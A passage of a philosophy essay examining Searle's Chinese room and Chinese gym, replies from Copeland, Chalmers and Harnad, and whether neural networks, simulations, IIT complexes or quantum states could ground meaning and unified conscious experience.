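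For readers who think the parallel activity matters, Searle also imagines a Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English, each doing the job of a unit or connection in the network. In Copeland's more detailed version, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the men pass each other plastic tokens, green for connections that excite a unit and red for connections that inhibit it. Each man has a list of whom to give tokens to and how many. To train the network, someone shouts out changes to the lists. No one in the gym understands Chinese, and Searle says the system as a whole has no way to learn it.

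Others had imagined similar crowds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that they translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China telephoning one another in the same pattern as the neurons of someone in pain. He asked whether the population could be in pain even if no individual was.

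Churchland and Churchland make two objections to the gym. First, it doesn't matter that none of the men understands Chinese, since no neuron understands English either. Second, a gym is much too small. The brain's neurons have an average of more than 10³ connections, so a simulation with one person per connection would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of over 10,000 Earths. They think that if someone did assemble such a crowd and copy every pathway, we should assume by default that the result would be a slow, oddly made brain that could think.

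Searle accepts that a large enough gym might have mental features that no individual man has. But he says this would have nothing to do with computation, because the man in the room can do the same computation serially without understanding anything. He uses this serial case to argue that the gym's parallel activity is irrelevant to any theory that explains the mind by computation.

### The trilemma

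Searle (1993), in *The Failures of Computationalism*, turned these replies into a trilemma for anyone who thinks that a connectionist network could have a mind because of the kind of network it is. He asks what makes two networks the same kind, and considers three answers:

- **The computation they perform.** A universal Turing machine can perform it too, and so can the man in the room. The Chinese room argument applies.
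- **Their formal pattern of units and connections, in any material.** The men in the gym can have the same pattern. The Chinese gym argument applies.
- **Physical features, such as voltages.** The theory is now speculative neurobiology and no longer a theory about computation.

The trilemma does not rule out networks with minds. Searle says a network identical to his brain, molecule for molecule, would duplicate it. He thinks it is an empirical question whether other physical networks have the necessary causal powers, but adds that nobody designed existing networks to have them. He claims that if a network has a mind, its physics is responsible, not its computation. This widens the gap in the original suggestion between brains and connectionist networks.

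Like a neural network, the gym operates "at several different physical locations simultaneously", which Searle says tempts people to think networks share the brain's causal powers. One man holds the tokens for "red" while another holds the tokens for "square" and a third waits to receive tokens from both. Searle thinks it is out of the question that anything in the gym could cause mental states. If he is right, activity in many places at once is not enough for any experience, so it is not enough for a unified one.

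Searle supports this with an example about cocaine, which affects the brain partly by interfering with the reabsorption of the neurotransmitter norepinephrine. Suppose that messenger boys in the gym play the norepinephrine molecules, desks play the receptors, and witches play the cocaine. The witches push the boys away from the desks, so the boys wander about. Searle finds the idea that the gym would then feel high absurd. In a response published with Searle's paper, Harnad called the example a red herring because researchers offer networks as models of how the brain works physiologically, not of how drugs affect it. He also called the gym a caricature.

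Harnad has a point, because Searle's only reason to think that the gym has no experience is that it seems obvious, and the example of the magnet in the dark room was meant to make us wary of such reasons. But the gym is still a problem for anyone who believes that simultaneous activity is what unifies experience. They must either accept that the gym has a unified experience or name something that it lacks. They might say that it is too slow, since passing tokens takes seconds and neurons take milliseconds. Speed determined whether the magnet lit the room. But speed doesn't affect which computation a machine performs, so anyone who gives this answer is relying on physics rather than computation to explain why experience is unified.

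### From the man to the system, and from the gym to the network

The most popular reply to the Chinese room is the systems reply. It grants that the man does not understand Chinese, but holds that the whole system of man, rule book and baskets does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and the contents of the baskets and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The man would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

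Copeland objects that the Chinese room argument is invalid. If Bill, who cleans a company's offices, has never sold pyjamas to Korea, it does not follow that the company hasn't. Similarly, if the man does not understand Chinese, it does not follow that the system he works in doesn't. Copeland does not claim that the system understands, and he thinks that the Yale program did not.

If the man memorises everything, the system becomes part of him. Copeland says that to conclude that the system does not understand Chinese, Searle now needs the principle that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it. Copeland gives a counterexample in which researchers kidnap a man and program a small area of his brain to prove theorems in tense logic, the logic of "was" and "will be". The man watches the theorems appear on a screen but cannot understand them, so part of him can prove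 theorems that he cannot. Searle could insist that the man *can* prove them without realising it. But then the man in the Chinese room might also understand Chinese without realising it, and his denial would no longer count as evidence that he does not.

Searle has another argument against the systems reply. He accepts that wholes can have features their parts lack, since water is liquid although no single molecule is, and a brain is conscious although no neuron is. But he says that in these cases the parts *cause* the feature of the whole, whereas strong AI holds that the right program *is* a mind. This difference does not seem to help him, because a company's sales to Korea consist of what its staff do, rather than being caused by it, and the company still makes sales that Bill does not.

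The gym argument has this problem too, and Copeland adds a second one. Searle infers that the gym does not understand Chinese because the men in it do not, and then that the network the gym simulates does not understand it either. But he often warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing. A computer simulation of digestion cannot digest a pizza, although a stomach can, so a simulation's lack of some power does not show that the real thing lacks it.

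However, Copeland makes an exception for computation. An exact simulation of a computational process just is that process, so if a network understands Chinese because of its computation, an exact simulation of it must also understand. How badly the gym argument fails therefore depends on what understanding depends on:

| Step in the argument | If understanding depends on computation | If it depends on the physical network |
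|---|---|---|
| No man in the gym understands, so the gym does not | Does not follow | Does not follow |
| The gym does not understand, so the network does not | Follows if the simulation is exact | Does not follow |

The same table applies to phenomenal binding. If binding depends on computation, a gym that simulates a network exactly binds whenever the network does. If binding depends on something physical, the gym may fail to bind even though the network does, just as a model of a stomach doesn't digest food. Neither possibility shows that real networks cannot bind. Copeland also doubts that a crowd could ever simulate a large network exactly. He suggests that our intuitions about such a crowd would be unreliable, since it could exist only in a world very unlike ours.

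### Can meaning arise at a higher level than the rules?

Chalmers uses his distinction between symbolic and subsymbolic systems to give networks a better defence than the claim that they do not manipulate symbols. Searle's argument works best against a symbolic program, since it is hard to see how shuffling arbitrary labels such as ELEPHANT could make one of them mean "elephant".

In a subsymbolic network, the rules operate only on units and connections, which have no meaning and aren't claimed to have any. The patterns that represent things have an internal structure, which arbitrary labels lack.

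A small invented example may help. Suppose that a network represents three animals with patterns over four units, none of which stands for anything by itself:

```
elephant      1  1  0  1
rhinoceros    1  1  0  0
dog           0  0  1  0
```

The patterns for elephant and rhinoceros differ in one place, while those for elephant and dog differ in all four. If the network learns that elephants need a large enclosure, it will tend to treat rhinoceroses the same way. The labels ELEPHANT and RHINOCEROS in a symbolic program have no such similarity. If someone swaps the patterns for elephant and dog, the network will treat dogs like rhinoceroses. Chalmers adds that changing the weights to compensate for the swap would interfere with all the other representations. He concludes that a pattern represents what it does because of its internal structure.

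But the particular pattern matters less than this suggests. Suppose we move the third unit to the front, together with all its connections. Elephant becomes 0 1 1 1, rhinoceros becomes 0 1 1 0 and dog becomes 1 0 0 0, yet the network behaves exactly as before. The patterns still resemble each other in the same ways and have the same effects. Symbolic programs can have something similar, since a program can link ELEPHANT to LARGE, GREY and TRUNK. Chalmers himself thinks the most promising defence of symbolic programs is that their tokens get meaning from their interactions with each other. So any advantage networks have over symbolic programs is probably one of degree.

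Chalmers also attacks axiom 3 directly. He takes it to mean that no system that only follows rules can have contents. The brain is a counterexample, because it follows the laws of physics, and each neuron fires or stays silent without regard to what its inputs mean. He proposes a weaker axiom, that syntax at one level is never sufficient for semantics at the *same* level. This rules out semantics in symbolic programs, whose rules and meanings both apply to items such as ELEPHANT, but not in brains or connectionist networks, whose rules apply below the level of meaning.

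This counterexample does not refute Searle's claim. He grants that the brain runs a program, among other things. His Axiom 3 is only that syntax *by itself* is not enough for semantics, so he can hold that the brain follows rules but gets its contents from its biochemistry. To refute him, Chalmers would need a case in which following rules is clearly the source of the contents. Chalmers accepts that it is a mystery how meaning could arise from rules at a lower level, and points out that brains present the same mystery. This seems right, but it leaves open whether meaning could arise that way in networks.

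Even if the defence succeeds, it does not give neural networks an advantage over Turing machines, since either can run a subsymbolic model. The defence protects a kind of program, whatever machine runs it, so a laptop running a neural network would also escape the limits of symbol manipulation in the narrow sense.

### Symbols that connect to the world

Harnad accepts the Chinese room argument but draws a different lesson from it. If someone tried to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese, they could look up one string of characters after another without finding out what any of them meant. Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" is the question of how symbols could get meaning without relying on an outside interpreter.

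In *Grounding Symbols in the Analog World with Neural Nets*, Harnad (1993) proposes a solution that includes neural networks. Sensors convert light or sound into signals, and a network learns which features of the signals distinguish horses from other things. The system can then attach the symbol "horse" to that category. Once it has also learned "stripes", it can define a zebra as a horse with stripes and recognise the first one it encounters. Networks are useful here because they are good at learning categories from sensory signals. Harnad allows symbols to do some of the remaining work, and he does not require real parallel networks if a program can learn the categories equally well.

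Harnad also doubts that parallel activity matters by itself. He compares three rooms. The first contains a real parallel network that converses in Chinese, the second a computer simulation of it, and in the third Searle carries out the simulation by hand. All three go through corresponding states. If Searle does not understand Chinese, neither does the computer. Harnad draws the same conclusion about the network unless there is an independent reason to think that real parallel activity is essential to a mind, and he knew of none. Phenomenal binding could provide such a reason, but only with an argument that real simultaneous activity unifies an experience and simulated activity does not.

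Harnad argues that the Chinese room argument fails against a robot with real sensors. Suppose that a robot appears to see a statue, and Searle tries to show that it does not by doing everything the robot does without seeing the statue himself. If he receives only numbers from the robot's camera, he sees nothing, but he is not doing the camera's part of the job. If he does the camera's part too, by looking at the statue, he sees it. He therefore cannot do everything the robot does without seeing the statue. Harnad acknowledges that this does not prove that the robot sees.

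Searle saw no reason to expect sensors, a computer and some networks to have the same causal powers as a brain, and he suspected that Harnad was again judging minds by what they can do. Chalmers objects instead that connecting a system to things such as horses could explain how its symbols refer to them, but Searle's argument is about contents that a brain would have even if it were kept alive in a vat. Such a brain could presumably also have a unified experience of a red square beside a blue circle without either shape being present. So sensory connections may help explain what an experience is about, but they leave open why its contents occur together.

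### Language models

Recent papers apply the same arguments to language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the reasoning from Searle and Harnad to the "octopus test", which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed in 2020. In the test, an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages two people send each other, without ever encountering the things they write about. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however large it is. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that ambiguity prevents such models from connecting words to definite concepts, at least with current architectures and training methods. This resembles the problem with the tape that could be about either coloured shapes or Rita and Boris. Kim (2026), in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, objects that the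 room is persuasive because we imagine a man with a fixed rule book, and that the intuition weakens when the system works differently. Learning alone would not have persuaded Searle, since the man could follow further rules for rewriting the book, much as the men in the gym change their lists. Chalmers's reply is stronger, because language models represent words with long lists of numbers and their rules operate on the individual numbers. The octopus is an imperfect comparison for the many models that also learn from images, but the images reach them as numbers, which Searle would presumably count as more symbols.

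### What would make this an argument about unity?

The debate has been about whether symbols or patterns mean anything to the system that uses them. Searle later stated his conclusion in terms of consciousness as well, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his original argument does not directly support this. A program might understand language without being conscious, or a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language. Harnad, however, holds that a thought has meaning of its own only if there is something it is like to think it. Even if he is right, that would not explain why several contents should belong to one experience.

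An older thought experiment is closer to this question. In the early eighteenth century, Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine as big as a mill, so that a visitor could walk inside. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that we must look for perception in a simple substance, not in a compound or a machine. He excluded machines partly because they have parts, a reason that axiom 3 does not mention.

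To turn Searle's argument into one about unity, we could replace his second and third axioms:

- Human experience is phenomenally bound.
- Syntax by itself neither amounts to phenomenal binding nor guarantees it.

With these changes, the argument is still valid, and its conclusion is that running a program neither amounts to having a bound experience nor guarantees one. But the new axiom about syntax needs its own defence, and Searle's reasons for the old axiom do not easily support it.

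The man in the Chinese room reports that he does not understand Chinese. If he worked through a program that processes the scene with the red square and the blue circle, he would likewise report that he sees neither shape. This would show at most that he has no experience of the scene. It would not show whether unity in particular is missing, and his own experience of the paper and the rule book is presumably unified throughout.

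The gym is more useful because its parts are conscious. Suppose one man looks at a red card, another looks at a drawing of a square, and they exchange tokens. It seems that nobody experiences a red square. This is like James's example of the twelve men, except that these men communicate. But it doesn't follow from "no man experiences a red square" that the gym doesn't, which is the same gap that Copeland found. The philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the neurons would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understood English, and they would be wrong. Closing the gap requires another premise, such as James's claim that feelings do not sum themselves or Pearce's claim that classical parts never form a single mind.

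A better counterpart to Searle's point about interpretation concerns how many subjects a computer contains. Suppose a computer alternates between two six-rule programs, one that names the colour of the square and one that names the colour of the circle. A programmer can describe this as two programs or as one program with two parts. If only our choice of description determines which it is, the computation does not determine how many subjects there are, if any. But the number of subjects should not depend on how we describe the computer, so something other than computation would have to determine it.

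A functionalist can reply that we have more to go on than the description. Whether the two programs use each other's results is a fact about what causes what in the machine, and she can count subjects by these causal links. To refute her, the argument needs the further premise that causal links of the kind a program sets up can never unify an experience. But a program can set up the same causal links as the weighted connections of a connectionist network, so this premise would also deny unity to networks defined by their units and weights. It would leave open only whether the physical features of some networks could unify an experience.

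## Does it matter whether a network is built or only simulated?

If some physical feature of a network unifies experience, a network built from physical units could have an experience that a step-by-step simulation of it lacks. This is the version of reading (c) in which networks, and not only brains, could differ from symbol manipulation. But most of today's neural networks run as programs, so they would not differ from symbol manipulation in this way.

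### Three units in a ring

Take three units, A, B and C, with connections from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Each connection has a weight of 1, and a unit outputs 1 if its input exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Each unit therefore copies what the unit before it was doing a moment ago. If only A starts on, the activity travels round the ring:

1 0 0 → 0 1 0 → 0 0 1 → 1 0 0

In a network built from three physical units, all three work at once, so B switches on as A switches off.

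A serial processor keeps the three activations in memory and changes them one at a time. Suppose it starts with A. C is 0, so A becomes 0. To update B, the processor now needs A's old value, which it has just erased. It would set B to 0, then C, and the activity would die out. To prevent this, the programmer has the processor copy the old values into a buffer first and read its inputs from there:

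| Step | A B C in memory | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 0 0 | empty |
| Copy the old values | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| Update A | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| Update B | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| Update C | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 |

The memory ends the round with 0 1 0, just as the built network does, and the two will match at the end of every round, however long they run. Partway through the round, though, the memory held 0 0 0, a state the built network never enters. If the built network did enter it, it would stay there, because no unit would have any activity to copy.

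The causes differ as well. In the built network, C acts on A through the wire between them, but in the computer no wire connects the memory cell for C to the cell for A. The processor reads one cell and writes to another, using the same circuits for all three units. Showing that any of this matters for experience requires a theory of which physical facts experience depends on.

### Experience as a stable pattern

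O'Brien and Opie (1999) offer such a theory in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*. They distinguish two ways to explain why some of the brain's representations are conscious: a "process theory" appeals to what the brain does with a representation, while a "vehicle theory" appeals to what the representation is. In Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which is a process theory, many specialised unconscious processors compete for access to a workspace, and whatever gets in goes out to the rest of the brain and becomes conscious. O'Brien and Opie propose a vehicle theory, in which an experience *is* a stable pattern of activation in a physical network. Such a pattern occurs when the network's neurons fire simultaneously, each at a constant rate.

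They require stability because the activations in an unsettled network change too quickly to form a definite pattern that could represent one thing. A network also needs steady input to settle, so only settled networks can pass definite information to others. This would explain why dreamless sleep is unconscious even though neurons keep firing at random. Real networks can settle many times a second, so a series of separate patterns might still make up a continuous stream of experience.

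The theory also offers an explanation of why some experiences resemble each other. People can tell at least 10,000 colours apart and can judge which of two is closer to a third. If a colour experience is a pattern over *n* neurons, it corresponds to a point in an *n*-dimensional space, and similar colours lie close together. In a commentary published with the article, the computer scientist Drew McDermott replied that any reasonable theory would place colours in a space like this. He added that it is easy to build networks that classify colours this way without being conscious.

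On this view, simulations have no experiences because they have no stable patterns. O'Brien and Opie argue that a real pattern consists of connected elements, each with some amount of a physical quantity such as firing rate, whereas a simulation contains only symbols that describe those amounts. A neuron that fires 40 times a second fires twice as often as one that fires 20 times. But a computer stores these rates in binary as 101000 and 010100, which contain the same number of 1s, so the cells that hold the larger number need not have more of any physical quantity.

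They say the most vivid sign of the difference is that simulations run much more slowly than real networks. But the speed depends on the hardware. A processor that does a billion multiplications a second can update 1,000 fully connected units a thousand times a second, which is faster than most neurons ever fire.

They also compare a simulated pattern to a simulated hurricane, much as Searle did with digestion. They grant in a note that the cases differ in that a computer simulating a network is one computing device simulating another. They think the simulation still leaves things out, including experience. Functionalists deny this, so the hurricane comparison illustrates the claim but doesn't support it.

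### One experience or thousands?

The brain contains hundreds or perhaps thousands of specialised networks, and at any moment many of them are in a stable state. O'Brien and Opie conclude that a person's consciousness at any given moment is a sum of many distinct experiences, each produced in a different part of the brain. They compare it to a multitrack recording, in which every instrument has its own track.

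O'Brien and Opie's main evidence comes from brain damage. The neuroscientist Semir Zeki described a woman who lost the ability to see motion after damage outside her primary visual cortex. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, and she could not tell when to stop because she did not see it rise in the cup. She could still perceive motion by hearing and touch, and her sight seemed otherwise normal. They think that if damage to one place removes one element of experience and leaves the rest, the simplest explanation is that the brain generates that element there.

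They then explain why these separate experiences *seem* to belong together. A typist sees and feels a keystroke at the same time because the brain produces the visual and tactile patterns simultaneously. Evolution presumably favoured brains that did this. Colours stay with shapes because every visual element includes a location, so the brain represents red-on-the-left and square-on-the-left. The experiences seem to belong to one person because they share a point of view, or because the person continually tells a story about herself.

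Labelling features with locations, as a vision transformer does, binds them functionally but does not put the red and the square into one experience. On O'Brien and Opie's theory, there is something it is like to see red on the left and something it is like to see a square on the left, but no single experience has to include both. The shared location is like the words "this is all one island" on every sheet of the map. So the theory distinguishes built networks from simulated ones, but loses most of the unity that the suggestion was supposed to explain.

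The theory treats a pattern across a thousand neurons as one experience rather than a thousand tiny ones. Physical connections between the neurons cannot fully explain this, because the brain's networks are also connected to each other. The theory therefore needs a principle that makes a single network a unit but not a group of connected networks.

Max Coltheart, another commentator, thought the theory implied that people are conscious of too much at once. He imagined someone who identifies a train through binoculars and then notices an aeroplane above it. If the networks for both are stable, the theory implies that the person is conscious of both. O'Brien and Opie accept this and say that the person attends to only one, but Coltheart said that in his own experience he was only ever conscious of one thing at a time.

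### Too many stable patterns

If every stable pattern is an experience, the brain's unconscious networks can never fully settle. In *What's new here?*, Mangan calls this a huge problem, because a network usually provides the most information once it has settled. Most of the brain's networks would have to do without this advantage for no known reason. Mangan finds no support for the idea in studies of neurons, in behaviour or in connectionist modelling, and says that the whole theory "rises or falls on this point". His objection carries some weight because he also favours a vehicle theory. He prefers versions in which networks that are still settling can contribute to experience, since these can also explain vague and fleeting feelings.

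Axel Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez give a possible counterexample: the light receptors of the retina can hold stable patterns of which we never seem to become aware. O'Brien and Opie could reply that such patterns are experiences that people fail to notice or remember. They give a similar explanation for experiments in which people heard an ambiguous sentence in one ear and a clue to its meaning in the other. The clue affected how people understood the sentence, although they could report nothing systematic about the clue afterwards. O'Brien and Opie suggest that people's attention wandered to the ear with the clue, and that they were briefly aware of the clue but forgot it. As support, they cite later experiments that controlled attention better and found no such effect.

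This reply is harder to apply to blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond correctly to things in a part of the visual field where they say they are blind. Kentridge pointed out that some of these patients judge the stimulus correctly yet report no experience even when researchers ask after every trial, which leaves little time to forget one. He thought the theory might survive if the relevant information guides action without ever becoming explicit as *visual* information, but then we need a test for explicitness that does not depend on whether the person is conscious of the information.

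Small networks are also a problem. Daniel Gilman asked whether a stable network of 28 cells in a dish would be conscious, and of what. Josef Perner and Zoltan Dienes imagined a real network of electronic chips with a stable pattern. They expected everyone to agree that it would be no more conscious than a thermostat, and asked what difference replacing the chips with neurons would make. O'Brien and Opie's official hypothesis concerns networks of neurons, so it is unclear whether it applies to a network built in silicon. McDermott noticed this and suspected that their intuitions about such cases were inconsistent.

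Others doubted that stability was the right property. Activity in the ring of three units never stops moving, so it never counts as stable by O'Brien and Opie's definition, although it repeats exactly every three steps. Dennett and Chris Westbury pointed out more generally that a network can cycle in a regular way that another network would detect only by sampling it at the right place and frequency. They concluded that stability depends partly on whatever reads the network, so it is not a purely internal property. Dan Lloyd and George Reeke, who were more sympathetic to the theory, advised dropping the stability requirement. But if any pattern of activation is enough for consciousness, the theory needs another explanation of why so much of the brain's activity is unconscious.

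### Unity as irreducible cause and effect

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, keeps the unity that O'Brien and Opie give up. It begins with claims meant to be true of every possible experience, including that each experience is a single whole. As Percy and Gómez-Emilsson explain, an experience can be a single whole and still feel fragmented. Seeing a chair while listening to unrelated music is one experience, because otherwise the person could not experience the two as unrelated.

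In the theory, the physical counterpart of this wholeness is the way a system affects itself. The ring is a simplified example. If its present state is 1 0 0, its next state must be 0 1 0. If the connection from C to A is cut and a coin toss decides A's input, the probability of 0 1 0 falls from 1 to ½, so the cut reduces the ring's power to determine its next state. Any other way of dividing the ring also breaks a connection in each direction, so every cut makes a difference.

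In a chain, by contrast, A affects B and B affects C, but neither B nor C affects A. Cutting off all influence from B and C on A therefore changes nothing, so the chain is reducible to its parts. IIT's measure of irreducibility, φ (phi), depends on the cut that makes the least difference, and on a system's past states as well as its future ones. φ is zero for the chain and greater than zero for the ring.

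Overlapping groups of units may each have some φ, but according to IIT, a group forms a "complex" only if it has more φ than any group that overlaps it. Each complex has its own experience. In the ring, no two units form a loop without the third, so the complex is the whole ring. Every unit belongs to exactly one complex, though a complex may consist of a single unit.

IIT's answer to James depends on a further principle, that "what exists is what exists the most". Once units form a complex, they no longer exist as separate things in their own right. In James's example, it would be as if the twelve men ceased to exist and a single thinker took their place, so nobody would be left to think only one word. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson accept that the principle is enough to solve the phenomenal binding problem, but they call it a metaphysical assumption. The principle also has strange results, for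 example that a complex in part of a cat's brain exists as one thing in its own right while the whole cat does not.

IIT does not derive unity from anything more basic. Someone who doubts that a group of neurons can have one experience may equally doubt that the neurons cease to exist when they affect each other in the right way. But IIT gives a definite principle for where one mind ends and another begins, which O'Brien and Opie's theory lacks.

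### What IIT implies about machines

Because φ depends on physical causes and effects, IIT treats the ring and its simulation differently. Under the theory, the built ring is a complex and has a tiny experience. The computer's memory cells for A, B and C do not affect each other directly, so they do not form the same complex. The computer's φ depends on how its own transistors affect one another, and their wiring stays the same whether the program simulates a ring or a brain.

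In 2024 Graham Findlay, Tononi and other colleagues tested this with a theoretical model in which a very simple stored-program computer, made of on-off units, simulated another system of such units. The two systems were functionally equivalent, but by IIT's measures they did not have the same experience, whichever system the computer simulated. Defenders of IIT expect a conventional computer to break up into many small complexes with very little φ each. That would make it closer to Pearce's micro-experiential zombie than to a system with no consciousness at all.

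According to IIT, a silicon chip with a separate physical circuit for each unit, and with feedback between the circuits, could have a large complex and therefore a rich unified experience. A "neuromorphic" chip, one designed to resemble the brain, may or may not meet these conditions. Some of these chips save space by using one circuit to update many simulated neurons in turn, as the serial processor did with A, B and C.

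This supports reading (c) for some networks only. Like the chain, a purely feedforward network has no φ as a whole, even if an engineer builds every unit and connection. Feedback also occurs outside neural networks. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have more φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. If he is right, the important distinction is between kinds of wiring, which the terms "neural network" and "symbol manipulator" describe poorly.

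### A self that moves

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson raise a difficulty about how complexes change over time. IIT usually identifies a person's waking self with the "main complex", the complex with the most φ in the brain. But φ depends on which neurons are active as well as on how they are connected, so the main complex can grow, shrink or move from one moment to the next even if no connection changes.

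They measure such a move by the smallest number of connections between any unit in the old main complex and any unit in the new one. Moves of distance 0 or 1 seem harmless. At distance 0, the two complexes share a unit. For example, a complex of four units might gain a fifth, which could correspond to a feeling of expanded awareness. At distance 1, the self leaves its old units for neighbouring ones.

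If the distance is 2 or more, the old and new complexes share no units and are not neighbours. For example, a complex in one part of the brain might have the most φ until a separate one elsewhere overtakes it. Perhaps the person stays with the original complex and a second, larger consciousness appears in the same brain, in which case a person's consciousness is not always the largest one in their head. Or perhaps the person moves to the new complex, jumping across the brain without passing through anything in between.

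Percy and Gómez-Emilsson do not say which of these two results IIT should accept, and they describe three ways for it to avoid the choice. Its defenders could deny that selves last from moment to moment, so that no self has to stay or jump. They could replace the principle about existence, but the alternatives that Percy and Gómez-Emilsson consider seem to give human consciousness no causal role, which contradicts IIT's starting points. Or they could deny that experience needs binding, which would remove one of the theory's main attractions.

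We seem to give up the least by denying that selves last. This would not affect IIT's answer to the phenomenal binding problem, which concerns a single moment. We would lose only the belief that the person who finishes a sentence is literally the one who began it, which some philosophers reject for other reasons. But IIT starts from what introspection reveals, so its proponents cannot easily dismiss the impression that one's experience continues.

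### The 2025 test

Nobody can calculate φ for a brain, because there are too many ways to divide it into parts. Even if we count only divisions into two parts, there are 3 ways to divide three units and about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide a hundred. Researchers therefore test IIT indirectly, through its predictions about which brain activity accompanies experience.

The largest such test was an "adversarial collaboration", in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on what each theory predicts, and other researchers collect the data. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025. The test compared IIT with global neuronal workspace theory, a version of Baars's theory that gives the prefrontal cortex a central role. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded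 brain activity using functional MRI, magnetic sensors outside the head, and electrodes that some patients already had inside their skulls for medical reasons.

IIT's supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as the participant saw the picture. The researchers found the sustained activity but not the sustained synchrony. The consortium regarded the missing synchrony as a challenge to IIT's claim that connections within this region specify conscious experience. Supporters of the workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the picture disappeared, as the contents of consciousness were updated, but the researchers mostly did not find one.

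The missing synchrony matters because it was supposed to be a sign that the areas were working as one system. The theory's supporters can reply that synchrony is not φ, and that areas might affect each other without synchronising in a way the recordings would detect. But they chose the prediction themselves, so they cannot dismiss the result as irrelevant.

We can't learn much about simulations from either result. Every participant had a physical brain with plenty of feedback, and the two theories differed on where and when its activity becomes conscious. Even if all of IIT's predictions had been confirmed, we still wouldn't know whether experience depends on physical causation in the brain or on an organisation that a serial computer could share.

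### The same organisation, only slower

A functionalist holds that it could. In both versions of the ring, A's value at the end of a round is the same as C's value at the start, and would have been different if C's had been different. The same is true of B and A, and of C and B. The serial computer has these relations too, though it takes more steps. If they are what matters, the state 0 0 0 in its memory is an irrelevant detail of how the machine gets from one round to the next.

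Built networks have such details too. Three physical units never switch at exactly the same instant, so for a fraction of a microsecond the ring may also have no unit fully on. In an ordinary digital chip with one circuit for each unit, small storage circuits hold the old values until the next clock tick, as the buffer does in the simulation.

Dennett and Westbury apply this reasoning to O'Brien and Opie. They are baffled by the claim that a serial simulation lacks the right kind of stability, "as if the stability of a virtual machine were any less powerful" than that of an actual one. If the simulated pattern holds steady and affects the rest of the simulation in the right way, they see no further role for stability. They likewise argue that whether events seem simultaneous, such as the typist's sight and touch of a keystroke, depends on how the larger system treats them, not on when their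 representations occur. Joseph O'Rourke adds that a running program does contain stable physical patterns in the bits in its memory chips.

McDermott's question about a network of computers makes it harder to separate built networks from simulated ones. Each unit of the ring could be replaced with a small computer that runs the rule for that unit and sends its output along a wire to the next. This network is built, since its parts are separate and work at the same time, but each part is a simulation. One computer could then do the work of two units, and later of all three, without changing the outputs. Someone who believes that the first network has an experience and the last does not must say at which replacement the experience disappears or breaks up.

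IIT provides an answer in principle, since one can calculate φ at each stage. It allows units larger than a transistor and time steps longer than a clock tick, so its defenders must consider whole rounds of the simulation. They reply that different units may not share parts. The simulated A, B and C all depend on one processor, so they cannot count as three separate things that affect each other. This is a real physical difference between the machines, but functionalists will ask why it should matter to experience. Defenders of IIT answer by identifying experience with a particular structure of causes and effects, while functionalists identify it with a different one.

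The machines' reports cannot settle the dispute. If a built network reported that it saw a red square and a blue circle together, an exact simulation would report this in the same words. McDermott expects that a process theory could explain such reports completely, and that doctors would rely on it when they treat the brain. A vehicle theory could then be true without anyone needing it to explain what a person or machine does.

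## Could quantum states or electromagnetic fields supply the unity?

Someone who believes that the mind is physical but that separate parts can never share an experience has to find something in the brain that is not a collection of separate parts. The two main candidates are a quantum state that covers many neurons and the electromagnetic field that the brain's currents produce.

### Superposition and decoherence

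Suppose physicists fire molecules of 60 carbon atoms, one at a time, at a barrier with two narrow slits. Quantum theory assigns each route to a point beyond the barrier a number called an amplitude, which can be positive or negative (strictly, it is a complex number). To find the probability that a molecule arrives at the point, physicists add the two amplitudes and square the sum. If both amplitudes are 0.1, the probability is 0.2² = 0.04. At another point they may be 0.1 and −0.1, which add up to 0, so no molecules arrive there. If each molecule simply went through one slit or the other, each route would contribute 0.1² = 0.01, and the probability would be 0.02 at both points. Real molecules arrive in the uneven pattern, which physicists call interference. The molecule's state includes both routes, and this combined state is called a superposition.

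Interference disappears if the surroundings come to contain information about the route. When a stray gas molecule bounces off the carbon molecule, the gas molecule's new path depends on where the carbon molecule was. From then on, the probability is 0.02 at both points, as if the carbon molecule had taken only one route. This loss of interference is called decoherence, and a superposition is coherent as long as it can still show interference.

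A superposition can also cover several objects. Suppose a neuron for "red" and a neuron for "square" were in a superposition of both firing and both resting. The pair would have a definite quantum state, but neither neuron would have one of its own. Billiard balls and computer bits are different, because a list of what each one is doing describes them all completely. A group of neurons in a coherent state would therefore be one thing in a stricter sense than a football team is.

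### Pearce's conjecture and his test

Pearce conjectures that our experiences are such states. He holds that physics describes only the structure of the world, and that experience is what the world is like in itself. A brief superposition of the neurons that process colour, shape and motion would then be the experience of a coloured, moving object, and a rapid succession of these superpositions would be a waking mind. In dreamless sleep, the brain would consist only of tiny separate experiences. His view implies that superfluid helium and certain superconducting circuits are subjects of experience too, but plants are not. Pearce (2016) stresses that the idea requires no new physics, only that an effect most physicists would consider irrelevant to consciousness plays a role in it. He told Vinding that the idea is "only a conjecture, not an affirmation of belief".

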